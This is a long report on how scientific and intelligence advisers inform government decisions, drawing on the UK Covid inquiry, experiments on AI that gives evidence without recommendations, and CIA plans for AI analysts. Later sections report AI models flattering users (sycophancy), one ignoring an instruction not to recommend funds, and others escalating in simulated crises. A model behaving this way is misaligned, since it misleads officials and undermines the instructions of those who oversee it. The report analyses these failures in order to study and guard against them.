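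There is little evidence that Independent SAGE changed policy. The government went ahead with reopening schools and did not adopt elimination as its goal in England. Hallett calls the group one of the most visible outside commentators, which indicates reach more than influence. Its best claim to influence is that it made SAGE more open. The government released the names of SAGE's participants on May 4, the day Independent SAGE first met in public, and released the minutes later that month. But Vallance had started the process that led to publication, and the first papers had come out in March, so Independent SAGE may have sped up publication without causing it.

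The evidence on public trust is also weak. Edmunds told the inquiry that secrecy leads to speculation and distrust, and Hallett agrees that openness builds trust. Those are reasonable opinions about publishing advice, but they do not show whether recommending a policy makes people trust scientists more or less. The abuse of scientists does not show this either, because official advisers who kept their recommendations private suffered it too.

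The main argument for recommending policy openly is honesty. When advisers state their preferred policy and their reasons, critics can examine each separately, and ministers cannot easily claim that science left them no choice. An open recommendation can also draw attention to an option the government would prefer to ignore. An outside group is well placed to make one, because ministers cannot dismiss its members or change its instructions.

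The arguments against recommending policy are stronger for official advisers. SAGE's members knew about viruses and behavior, but a recommendation to close schools also depends on the value of lost education and wages, which SAGE had no remit to assess. If an official group had publicly called for a circuit-breaker, ministers would have found it harder to refuse, and even more responsibility would have moved to unelected advisers. Ministers might also have stopped asking for advice they expected to be used against them. These arguments are weaker for Independent SAGE, which had no official standing to lose. A country can have both kinds of group, provided the public can tell them apart.

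### What ministers have to supply

An adviser who gives only evidence needs to know what the official wants to achieve. When Robert Hoyle, a Welsh government scientist, asked about the strategy at his first advisory meeting, the answer was essentially to reduce harm. That was too vague to help, because closing a school reduces one harm and increases another. Given a goal such as "keep hospitals within capacity, and close schools last", scientists could have worked out which measures met it without deciding for themselves how much education was worth. The Institute for Government also lists setting clear objectives among the inquiry's lessons for current ministers.

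Ministers have reason to avoid stating clear goals, because people can see when a government misses them. Clear goals also make it easier for advisers to slant their estimates, just as knowing an official's decision threshold makes it easier for intelligence analysts to do so. Publishing the goals would at least let outsiders look for such slanting.

The official and the adviser also need to agree on a list of options, including some that ministers don't already find acceptable. From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE meetings, which made the modellers' work more useful by giving them, in Edmunds's words, a "better understanding of what could be conceivable policy". But in early March 2020 a lockdown had not seemed conceivable, so a list confined to conceivable policies would have left it out. Hallett wants advisers to offer a "menu of options" and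 says that this should not be confused with making policy. The menu should include the option of doing nothing new and state its costs, which the Treasury's brief on the circuit-breaker left out.

Finally, the official has to take public responsibility for the choice. Hallett suggests that ministers say "informed by the science", though she admits that even this phrase leaves out the competing considerations. Ministers would do more by explaining what else they weighed and why they preferred one option than by changing the slogan. Hallett recommends that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice as early as possible, with exceptions for reasons such as national security and personal safety. If the government had done so in September 2020, the public could have read SAGE's list alongside the Treasury's objections while the decision was still open.

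The UK Government (2026) replied in March that it "broadly agrees" with the inquiry's recommendations. It acknowledged the finding that its predecessor had failed to turn scientific advice into coherent policy in a transparent way, and agreed that decision-makers need a range of options. But none of Hallett's five formal recommendations on scientific and technical advice requires ministers to state their goals or advisers to offer several options. The government concentrated on her formal recommendations in its response and passed her other findings to policy teams to consider.

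Its promise on publication is also weaker than she asked for. SAGE's papers will come out "as and when appropriate", and as soon as practicable. The government of the day will weigh the risks of sharing technical advice against factors that include "public opinion". A future government could therefore withhold a list like the one from September 2020 while defending a different choice.

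## Experiments on AI that gives evidence but no recommendation

Since 2022, several teams have compared the decisions people make when an AI recommends an answer with those they make when it only sets out the evidence. People who see no recommendation usually repeat fewer of the AI's mistakes. However, their decisions are not reliably more accurate, and they benefit less from the AI when it is more accurate than they are.

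### Bluster and Prudence

Most AI decision tools give an answer and then justify it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes an alternative called evaluative AI and illustrates the difference with two imaginary friends, both with good judgment. Bluster always tells you which decision is right, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any new idea if you change your mind, but never gives you an answer. When Miller polled an audience of more than a hundred people, three preferred Bluster.

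Tarvia, the invented country in the sanctions example, sells missile parts but lets American aircraft use an airfield. Under the usual design, the AI recommends sanctions on the two trading companies and explains that they would reduce the sales without much risk of losing the airfield. If the official asks about cutting off the state bank, the AI explains why that would be worse. Miller points out that such explanations contain only evidence for the recommended option and against the others. They are little help to an official who suspects the AI is wrong.

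Under evaluative AI, the official starts by saying she is inclined to cut off the bank. The AI replies that this would probably reduce the sales by more than half, but with a roughly even chance of losing the airfield. She asks about the trading companies and gets the case for and against in the same form. She then asks what would happen if Washington did nothing. The AI never ranks the options. A colleague who cared less about the airfield could get the same answers and choose to cut off the bank. This is close to the comparison of options that Sherman Kent allowed.

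Miller recommends the design for fairly important decisions that come up rarely, when the person is accountable and has time to explore. Decisions about sanctions fit that description. He would also let the AI narrow a long list of possibilities to the plausible ones, so it would still influence which options the official considered.

In most of the experiments, participants answer a simple factual question, such as which of two meals contains more fat, rather than choose a policy. The AI's "recommendation" is its answer to that question. An intelligence analyst would call that answer an assessment, and Kent's rule allows it. An AI that withholds it is therefore withholding more than an analyst has to. The AI withheld advice about what to do only in the studies of pilots and investors described below.

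### The first experiments

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's answer. They made some people wait, made others decide before seeing the recommendation, and showed it to others only on request. By Miller's account, these methods slightly reduced overreliance (following the AI's advice when it is wrong) but did not significantly improve performance. Participants also liked these methods least.

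Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested leaving the recommendation out. Their participants looked at pairs of meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fiber. A simulated AI helped with some questions, and later questions about the same nutritional facts tested whether people had learned anything. In an experiment with 251 people, a recommendation with an explanation improved their choices, but they learned no more than people who had no help. The result was the same when 268 people made their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation. But when 221 people saw only an explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, they made better choices and also learned. A repeat with 300 people confirmed this finding.

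This was encouraging for evidence-only advice, but the test was easy. The simulated AI was always right, so nobody could go wrong by following it. The explanations also nearly gave away the answer. For example, if only one of two meals contains avocado, someone who has just read that avocados are fatty has little left to work out.

### Accuracy

Later experiments used an AI that made mistakes. Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, asked 302 online participants whether each of twelve houses belonged in a low, medium or high price range. One group saw the AI's answer and its reasons, another saw only the reasons for that answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI gave the wrong price range for half of them.

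Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave 375 people in Germany twenty facts about each of four strangers, such as age and education, and asked how likely each stranger was to earn more than the median income. One group had no help, a second saw the AI's probability estimate, a third saw the evidence for and against, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group could press a button to see the evidence, which is the design closest to Miller's proposal.

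Both studies measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

| Study and outcome | Recommendation | Evidence only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, Brier score | 0.29 | 0.27 | Not tested |
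| Le and colleagues, total time | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes | Not tested |
| Kornowicz, Brier score | 0.173 | 0.185 if shown, 0.230 on request | 0.200 |
| Kornowicz, time per estimate | 41 seconds | 56 seconds if shown, 52 on request | 41 seconds |

The small advantage for evidence in the house-price study was statistically significant, but testing with an AI that is wrong half the time favors any design that makes people less likely to follow it. Kornowicz found no significant difference in accuracy among his five groups, although a small difference would have been hard to detect with only four estimates per person. The group whose version was closest to Miller's design had the worst average score, but only 57 of its 91 members opened the evidence in every round.

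Miller has since tested the idea himself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of sixteen words. The AI was right 70 percent of the time. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between those who saw the AI's answer, those who could only explore the evidence, and those who had no AI.

### Overreliance

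Withholding the answer has a clearer effect on overreliance. In the house-price study, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its recommendation gave the same answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for people who saw only the evidence for each price range. Some of that agreement was coincidence, since people can make the same mistake as an AI without its help. But evidence can also lead people to a wrong answer that nobody has recommended. For one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the medium range when the right answer was high. In a follow-up in which participants explained their choices, everyone who saw that evidence chose medium.

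In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tool for choosing where to land when the flight could not reach its destination. One version recommended up to three airports. Another made no recommendation but used yellow and red to highlight possible problems at nearby airports, starting in normal flight so that pilots could plan ahead. A third had both features, and the fourth had no AI.

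In the scenario meant to test overreliance, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The versions of the tool that gave recommendations ranked Hanover, the usual alternative, first. But other flights bound for Hamburg would head there too, and the tool had no information about traffic. One of the eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with six of eight given recommendations alone, four given highlights alone, and three given both. Only the difference between recommendations alone and no AI was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to rank the other versions.

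The highlights influenced pilots even without a recommendation. The tool marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red. Pilots without highlights dismissed the wet runways in a few words or did not mention them. Many who saw the red found it hard to ignore, even though they thought the runways were fine, and one said the red was why they had looked at Hanover.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave them a wrong label and no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the online participants about 76 percent. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

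Making the evidence easy to open may reduce overreliance without hiding the AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, participants saw the AI's verdict and could open the underlying evidence on the same screen. With the evidence available, they were good at judging the AI's output, whatever kind of explanation came with it. Easy access probably mattered, because participants in some earlier studies had to follow a link to another website, which a busy official is even less likely to do.

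### Time and effort

People usually take longer to use evidence than a recommendation. In the word experiment, people who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Kornowicz also found that evidence slowed people down, though participants did not report significantly more mental effort. Le and colleagues found no difference in time.

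The pilots were no slower without recommendations. After an engine failure, pilots decided 85 to 119 seconds faster with the three AI versions than with the version without AI. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots with both features decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although that result was only marginally significant. Many had already picked an airport in normal flight, so they could use the recommendation to confirm their choice. Officials could prepare similarly by reading the evidence on a likely crisis before it begins.

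The largest difference in time came from a study in which people had to write down their reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to build a portfolio of funds for a cautious 40-year-old. Each participant used two assistants: one recommended funds to buy or sell, and the other asked for the participant's plan and reasons, then inserted comments into the text. Participants spent an average of 17.5 minutes with the commenting assistant, nearly half of it writing the plan, and 8.6 minutes with the recommending one.

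Participants were evenly divided on the extra work. After using the recommending assistant, 86 percent felt confident in their decisions, compared with 67 percent after using the commenting one. More people also said the recommending assistant gave them new insights. More found the commenting assistant helpful, and its users' portfolios became slightly more diversified by some measures, but the study was too small to show which assistant led to better investments.

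### Keeping the person's judgment independent

Two people can be equally accurate but require different amounts of evidence before they act. Suppose two officials each misjudge 20 of 100 suspicious shipments. The first wrongly stops 15 and lets 5 dangerous ones through, while the second wrongly stops 5 and lets 15 dangerous ones through. The second official requires more evidence before stopping a shipment. As with Richard Jeffrey's vaccine, the person who has to act should choose how much evidence to require.

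Benk and Miller found that people who saw the AI's answer needed less evidence to conclude that a theme was present than people with no AI. Those who could only explore the evidence needed about as much as people with no AI. Knowing more about the task helped people find the themes but did not stop the AI's answer from lowering their standard of evidence. A lower standard is not necessarily worse, since participants without AI were very cautious. The problem for an official is that the AI's advice would have changed the standard without anyone deciding to change it.

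AI advice can also discourage people from suspending judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated these refusals, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, people with AI answered more questions but were right 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 75.9 percent for people without it. Paying for accuracy made people consult the AI less and override it more often, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Hardly anyone said "we do not know" about Iraq's weapons in 2002, although it was arguably the best available answer.

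A milder way to protect people's independence is to ask for their view before showing them the AI's. One of the pilots described doing this with a human colleague. The pilot said that if a captain names a favorite airport too early, the first officer simply agrees.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomized trial in which 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with help from a customized version of GPT-4, consulting it either from the start or after writing their own answers. Those who started with the AI scored 85 percent. The others scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after seeing the AI's view, which was not significantly different from the first group's score. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, physicians who started with the AI did significantly better, by 8.9 percent. The others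 may have been slower to give up an answer they had already committed to.

The AI's judgment did not stay independent either. The researchers had told it to analyze each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it relied on that answer anyway. An official who gives an AI an opinion and asks for a second one may get the same opinion back, so it is safer to ask the question without including the opinion.

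*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a method in which a person and an AI each answer without seeing the other's view. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news. In all ten, the method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. However, it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. It also gives the AI something like a vote, which may be acceptable for deciding whether a photograph is fake but not for deciding whether to impose sanctions.

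For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the development of an AI that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three hospital clinicians in Norway tried it with nine infants. To limit the AI's effect on care, they saw its estimate only after they had decided on treatment. They did not need to know how the AI worked, and came to trust it once a simple graph let them check its prediction against their own assessment. Sporsem and colleagues interpret this as a form of evaluative AI, although the system did give its own estimate of the risk. With so few infants and no comparison group, the study cannot show whether the clinicians' decisions improved.

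### The cost of withholding

If an AI is usually right and the person often isn't, hiding its answer prevents some mistakes and causes others. The balance depends on the AI's accuracy, as the house-price study shows. When the AI was right, 82.2 percent of answers in the recommendation group were also right, compared with 75.6 percent in the group that saw evidence for every price range. When the AI was wrong, 26.1 percent of answers in the recommendation group differed from the AI's, compared with 46.7 percent in the evidence group.

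Suppose that everyone who departed from a wrong answer found the right one. This assumption is generous, especially to the evidence group, because there were three price ranges to choose from. Suppose also that people would treat a better AI the same way. If that AI were right in 90 of 100 cases, the recommendation group would get about 77 right (90 × 0.822 + 10 × 0.261) and the evidence group about 73 (90 × 0.756 + 10 × 0.467).

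| Cases the AI gets right, out of 100 | Correct decisions with a recommendation | Correct decisions with evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 64 |
| 75 | 68 | 68 |
| 90 | 77 | 73 |

On these assumptions, withholding the AI's answer helps if the AI is right less than about three times in four, and hurts if it is right more often. The AIs in these experiments were weak by the standards of late 2026. Kornowicz's AI was a simple statistical formula that was right in 15 of 20 cases, and Benk and Miller set theirs to be right 70 percent of the time. Evidence-only designs will probably look worse in experiments with better AI.

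Berger and colleagues' data also suggest that ignoring good advice can be a bigger problem than following bad advice. In 21 percent of cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person's first judgment. People switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time, so they kept about 14 wrong answers per 100 cases. In another 13 percent of cases, the AI disagreed and was wrong. People kept their own answer 80 percent of the time, so they gave up fewer than 3 right answers per 100 cases. Hiding the AI's answer addresses the problem of following bad advice, which was the smaller of the two.

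Everett and colleagues' trial gives a rough idea of how much physicians might lose if an AI withheld its recommendations. Physicians scored 75 percent without the AI and 82 to 85 percent with it, so seeing its view gained them 7 to 10 points. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 percent, depending on the analysis. Physicians might have kept some of their gain if they had seen only the AI's evidence, but the trial didn't test this.

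On the other hand, withholding an answer does little harm if people would have misused it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' average performance, but background information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, although both partly reflected the same evidence. An official could make the same mistake by counting an AI's assessment and an agency's report as two independent sources when both rely on one informant, such as Curveball in the Iraq case.

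### From pilots and physicians to officials

None of these studies recruited government officials. The physicians and pilots are the closest match, because they make consequential decisions in their own field and have to answer for them. Online participants judging house prices for a few pounds have less reason to read the evidence carefully. But the pilots also overrelied on recommendations, so professional training would probably not protect officials completely.

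Officials may also want a particular answer, whereas participants in the word experiment had made no public commitment to one. An official who has already committed to a policy may welcome an AI's wrong assessment, or ignore a correct one as readily as Trump rejected his agencies' view of Iran in 2025. These experiments do not measure either reaction.

The larger difference is that most of the experiments used tasks with right answers. When an official is choosing between missile sales and an airfield, overreliance is hard to define, because whether following a recommendation is a mistake depends on what the official values. The investment study is the closest to this situation because it had no single correct portfolio. With the recommending assistant, 45 percent of participants' trades came directly from its advice. With the commenting assistant, 23 percent of trades were not in the participant's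 original plan. These percentages measure different things, but they suggest that writing a plan first helped people stick to it. Even in this study, the researchers set the goal by describing the investor.

While preparing the commenting assistant for the same study, the researchers instructed its language model not to recommend specific funds, but it occasionally did so anyway. A government that wanted an evidence-only adviser would have to check what the AI wrote as well as its instructions.

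How much an official loses when an AI withholds advice depends on which of the five levels of advice it leaves out. If it refuses to say whether Tarvia's president approved the missile sales, the official may lose a judgment better than her own. Kent's rule does not require that refusal. If the AI gives its assessments and forecasts but does not say how much the airfield is worth, she loses no accuracy, because that question has no correct answer. An adviser under Kent's rule would therefore avoid much of the loss of accuracy measured in these experiments. It would also give up much of the protection against overreliance, since officials can rely too heavily on a wrong assessment, as many did in 2002.

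Some recommendations depend on both facts and values. Once the official says she wants the largest reduction in sales that carries little risk to the airfield, the choice among the three options becomes mostly a question of fact, and an AI might answer it better than she could. Withholding the answer could then again lead to a worse decision. She could make this less likely by writing down her goal and preferred option first, asking the AI for its forecasts without mentioning that preference, and only then asking which option best meets the goal.

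## AI assistants in intelligence agencies and government offices

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in a speech that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and that AI "coworkers" would soon help analysts write their papers. Many officials outside the intelligence agencies can already question chatbots themselves, and the main federal rules on AI do not stop a chatbot from telling them what to do.

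### The CIA's plans

Ellis spoke at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington nonprofit. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects the year before. Accounts differ on whether humans helped write the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says they did not, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit* calls it "AI-assisted". The difference matters because an analyst who has checked a report can answer for it. Neither Defense One nor SCSP says what the report was about, who approved it or who read it.

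The AI coworkers will probably matter more than a single report. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Key judgments are the conclusions at the front of an estimate, and most of the public argument over the Iraq and Iran estimates was about them. Software that drafts them does part of the thinking, even if an analyst then rewrites every line. If the same software also checks the draft, it may miss its own mistakes.

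Ellis expects the AI coworkers to be on all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Within a decade, he said, officers will manage teams of AI agents. Humans would "still be looped into the process", according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, but that could mean anything from writing the conclusions to briefly looking at them. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because "it doesn't exist". By July the agency had reorganized its technology and purchasing offices, partly to adopt AI faster, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026).

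ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505, makes intelligence personnel "responsible and accountable" for analysis they derive from AI. Readers must be told, for example by a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. The directive does not require an analyst to approve each answer before an official sees it.

### Chatbots for policy officials

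Some officials already use the agencies' AI without waiting for an analyst's paper. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarizes public information from around the world and answers questions through a chatbot. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* argues that OSIRIS has begun to let policymakers work with intelligence directly. In a hypothetical example, an ambassador with half an hour before a meeting asks an AI system for the latest threat picture, tests an assumption against other scenarios and receives a "validated assessment". The article does not explain who would validate the assessment in that time. It also reports that some AI-generated products, apparently based on satellite and aerial imagery, already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

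Officials in other departments use general-purpose models. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, surveys their use in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). Hickok writes that more than three million military and civilian personnel use the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, which offers xAI's Grok and other models. Civilian agencies can get models from several companies through a service called USAi, whose operators say they have added no guardrails beyond those the companies supply.

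Britain's government announced a package of AI tools for civil servants in January 2025 and named it Humphrey, after the scheming official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. One tool summarized policy documents and helped prepare briefings, and another searched parliamentary debates so that officials could anticipate how members would react to a bill. Both were meant for officials who advise ministers. These officials are allowed to recommend policy, so they break no rule like Sherman Kent's when they ask an AI tool to draft a recommendation.

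Officials who have access to these tools may not rely on them much. Canter (2026) writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that someone working at the Pentagon would not know a revolution in white-collar work was under way. Yet the military has tried AI on work well beyond summarizing. Richards and Arrington (2026) report in *The Machine Staff* that an AI system had the job of building courses of action at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. A planner who has those options could easily go on to ask the system which is best.

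### When an official asks what to do

An intelligence analyst who is asked that question should decline to answer, or at most compare the options. Directive 505 sets no such limit on AI. It defines AI as a system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and it requires that staff be able to reject "AI-derived recommendations". The directive was evidently written for models that make recommendations, though the recommendations could be about routine work, such as which reports to read first.

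The rule against recommending policy may still apply to some AI answers. The intelligence agencies say publicly that they do not make policy recommendations, and a CIA chatbot that told an ambassador to support sanctions would seem to be making one on the agency's behalf. The same answer from a model run by the State Department's policy staff would not break the rule, because recommending policy is part of that staff's job. An official with access to both models could get an assessment from one and advice from the other, and might later forget which came from which.

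Developers could forbid policy recommendations in their terms of use, but the best-known restrictions limit what the government does with a model rather than the advice an official can request. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Officials who question an AI directly can also ask again more easily. When Joe Kent disliked the Venezuela assessment, he had to email analysts, who kept the emails, and wait for a second version. An official with a chatbot can rephrase the question in seconds. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of giving the answer the official wants each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting that answer at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The official can then forward it to colleagues as the AI's conclusion. Unless the system keeps the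 other answers, nobody else can tell how unusual it was.

In *AI and Expertise*, William Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot attend a foreign government's meetings or inspect an enemy's missiles, he explains, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe these things and make sense of them. An official who questions a model directly still relies on others to make sense of the evidence, but is unlikely to know who trained the model, chose its sources and wrote its instructions.

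### Directive 203 applied to a model

Directive 203 was written for people, but an agency could turn most of its standards into tests for a model. Timeliness is the easiest standard for a model to meet. An analyst can spend days coordinating with other agencies, while a model answers at once but without that coordination. A model can meet the requirement to use all available sources only if the agency lets it read them, so a model on an unclassified network may give a confident answer that one secret report would overturn.

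The sourcing standard would require a model to cite a report for each factual statement and describe the report's credibility. Hickok notes that language models sometimes invent plausible falsehoods. Software can catch a citation to a document that does not exist, but catching a citation to a real document that does not support the sentence takes more work. Neither check would have exposed Curveball, whose reports were genuine documents with false contents. A model could also count his many reports as separate sources unless it had information showing that they came from one man, and agencies restrict that kind of information to protect their sources.

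Directive 505 requires agencies to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. A December 2024 standard, described in MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*, covers how to cite open-source and AI-generated material. Both help a reader find the source, but neither shows whether the model relied on it or found it afterward to support an answer it had already reached.

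Probability estimates are easier to score because Directive 203 gives each probability term a percentage range. An agency can collect a model's past forecasts and check whether the events happened about as often as the terms implied.

| Term the model used | Directive's range | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 100 | 12 | 12% | Within range |
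| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | 60 | 29 | 48% | Within range |
| Likely | 55–80% | 120 | 108 | 90% | Too cautious |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 80 | 68 | 85% | Too confident |

A model whose terms match the results is well calibrated, but it can still be useless. Suppose that 31 of 100 suspected threats are real. A model that gives every one a 31 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an analyst tell which threats are real. A second model gives 30 of them an 80 percent chance, and 24 of those are real. It gives the other 70 a 10 percent chance, and 7 of those are real. This model is equally well calibrated and far more helpful. The Brier score, used in the house-price and income experiments, differs between them. The first model scores 0.21 and the second 0.11, and lower scores are better.

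OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence in its answers matched its accuracy closely before the last stage of training, which made it a more useful assistant, and less closely afterward. Newer models may do much better, but the result still gives agencies a reason to test the version they will use, after every change, instead of relying on a developer's earlier scores. They should test it on events that have not yet happened, because a model may have read about past ones in training. Many intelligence judgments can never be scored this way, because analysts may never learn the truth about questions such as whether the president of Tarvia approved the missile sales.

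Analysts must also keep evidence apart from judgment, and even routine editing may blur the two. Ellis wants the AI coworkers to edit for clarity. The Iraq paper of October 2002 lost phrases such as "we judge" partly through edits for style. An AI editor could remove the same phrases from thousands of papers because the sentences read better without them. An agency could guard against this by having software list every expression of doubt removed between the draft and the final text, and asking the analyst to approve each deletion.

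A model can produce alternative explanations faster than any analyst. The harder part of meeting the standard is finding one that the first answer's assumptions ruled out. In 2002 the council's vice chairman expected outside experts to be "an amen chorus", and ten copies of one model could easily agree just as uncritically. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20 percent chance of missing an error. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they miss it because of a shared blind spot, all three miss it 20 percent of the time, so the extra reviewers add reassurance without catching more errors. Models from different companies may be more independent than copies of one, but they are trained on much of the same material.

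Changed judgments are hard to explain when they come from a model, for reasons that seldom apply to human analysts. A model may change its answer because of new evidence, but also because the developer updated it, the official worded the question differently, or its output varies randomly. An agency that kept the old version could separate the effect of the new evidence from that of the update by running each version on the old evidence and on the new. Suppose the two versions gave the following chances of a coup, averaged over many runs.

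| | March evidence | June evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 32% |
| New model | 45% | 47% |

The official sees the forecast rise from "unlikely" in March to "roughly even chance" in June. Of the 17-point increase, 15 points came from the change of model and 2 from events in the country. Without the old version for comparison, the new model might persuasively explain how the June evidence had raised the risk. Directive 505 requires agencies to test for unexpected shifts in performance, but not to report a comparison of the two versions to the reader.

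Directive 203 also requires analysts to make difficult judgments instead of avoiding them. A model that answered every question about Tarvia with a list of reports would be neutral but would fail this standard.

### Sycophancy and policy leanings

Models most resemble the analysts in the earlier cases on the standard of independence from policy preference. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, closely resembles politicization, and both can lead to false conclusions without anyone ordering them. An analyst may shade a judgment to please a boss who controls promotions. A model has no career to protect, but developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

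Widely used models have shown evidence of this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The version of GPT-4 in Everett and colleagues' medical trial also seems to have relied on the physicians' answers. Hickok reports that xAI acknowledged sycophancy, deception and political bias in its documentation for Grok 4 but gave no meaningful detail about how it had addressed them. Newer models have replaced most of these, so an agency would have to test the model it uses.

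An agency could test a model for bias toward an official's views more easily than it could test people. The agency could give the model the same file on Tarvia three times: with no view attached, with a note that the official favors sanctions, and with a note that the official opposes them. If the model puts the chance that sanctions will work at 60, 72 and 49 percent respectively, changing the official's view from opposition to support raises the estimate by 23 percentage points. The Senate committee could only ask the Iraq analysts whether they had been pressured, but an investigator can run a model again without the pressure.

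The test would miss slant that comes from the task itself. The June 2002 paper on al-Qaeda was written under an instruction to "lean far forward". A model given the same instruction would produce an equally one-sided answer by following it, without flattering anyone. Readers therefore need to see the instruction along with the answer.

A model can also have policy leanings that no user prompted. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models act for rival countries in simulated crises. All five showed some tendency to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are long out of date. Their choices in the game were closer to recommendations than to assessments, so a rule limiting them to evidence would have hidden the leaning without removing it. A model inclined toward force might still emphasize evidence that a strike would succeed.

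One way to look for such a leaning is to swap the countries in a scenario. If a model describes a naval exercise as threatening when one country holds it and routine when another does, the analyst can check whether the evidence justifies the difference. Often it will, because countries have different records. The agency can also compare an assessment with what later happened, but there is no neutral level of willingness to use force against which to measure a recommendation.

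### Working beside a model

The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a warning in June 2026 about how generative AI affects the analysts who use it. The main concern was that AI influences how analysts frame a problem and which possibilities they consider, before they reach a conclusion. AI text sounds authoritative, so analysts may give it too much weight, and under a heavy workload they may accept it without much thought. They would then mostly be judging the AI's interpretations instead of forming their own.

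The journal also predicted that AI would push analysts toward the most common interpretation, even though the directive emphasizes alternatives and the agencies routinely record dissent. It said junior analysts might get less of the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches them judgment. These are predictions rather than findings, but the first fits Benk and Miller's result that seeing an AI's answer lowered people's standard of evidence.

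The State Department's analysts dissented in 2002 because they had studied the aluminum tubes and reached their own view. If analysts at every agency start from a draft by the same model, they may all sincerely agree, and the estimate would record no dissent because none had formed. Having analysts write the first draft could prevent some of this. Ellis's plan has AI both draft key judgments and compare drafts with the standards, and the comparison is much safer when an analyst wrote the draft.

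The remedies in the June warning were to label what AI contributed and disclose the prompts, use several models, protect formal methods of dissent, teach analysts about AI's weaknesses, and keep logs that investigators can examine after a mistake. All of these would take time, and much of AI's appeal is its speed. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Justin Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, argues that systems which reward speed and easy reading make restraint harder to sustain, usually without causing an immediate error. Edmondson attributes this to the systems themselves, not anyone's intention.

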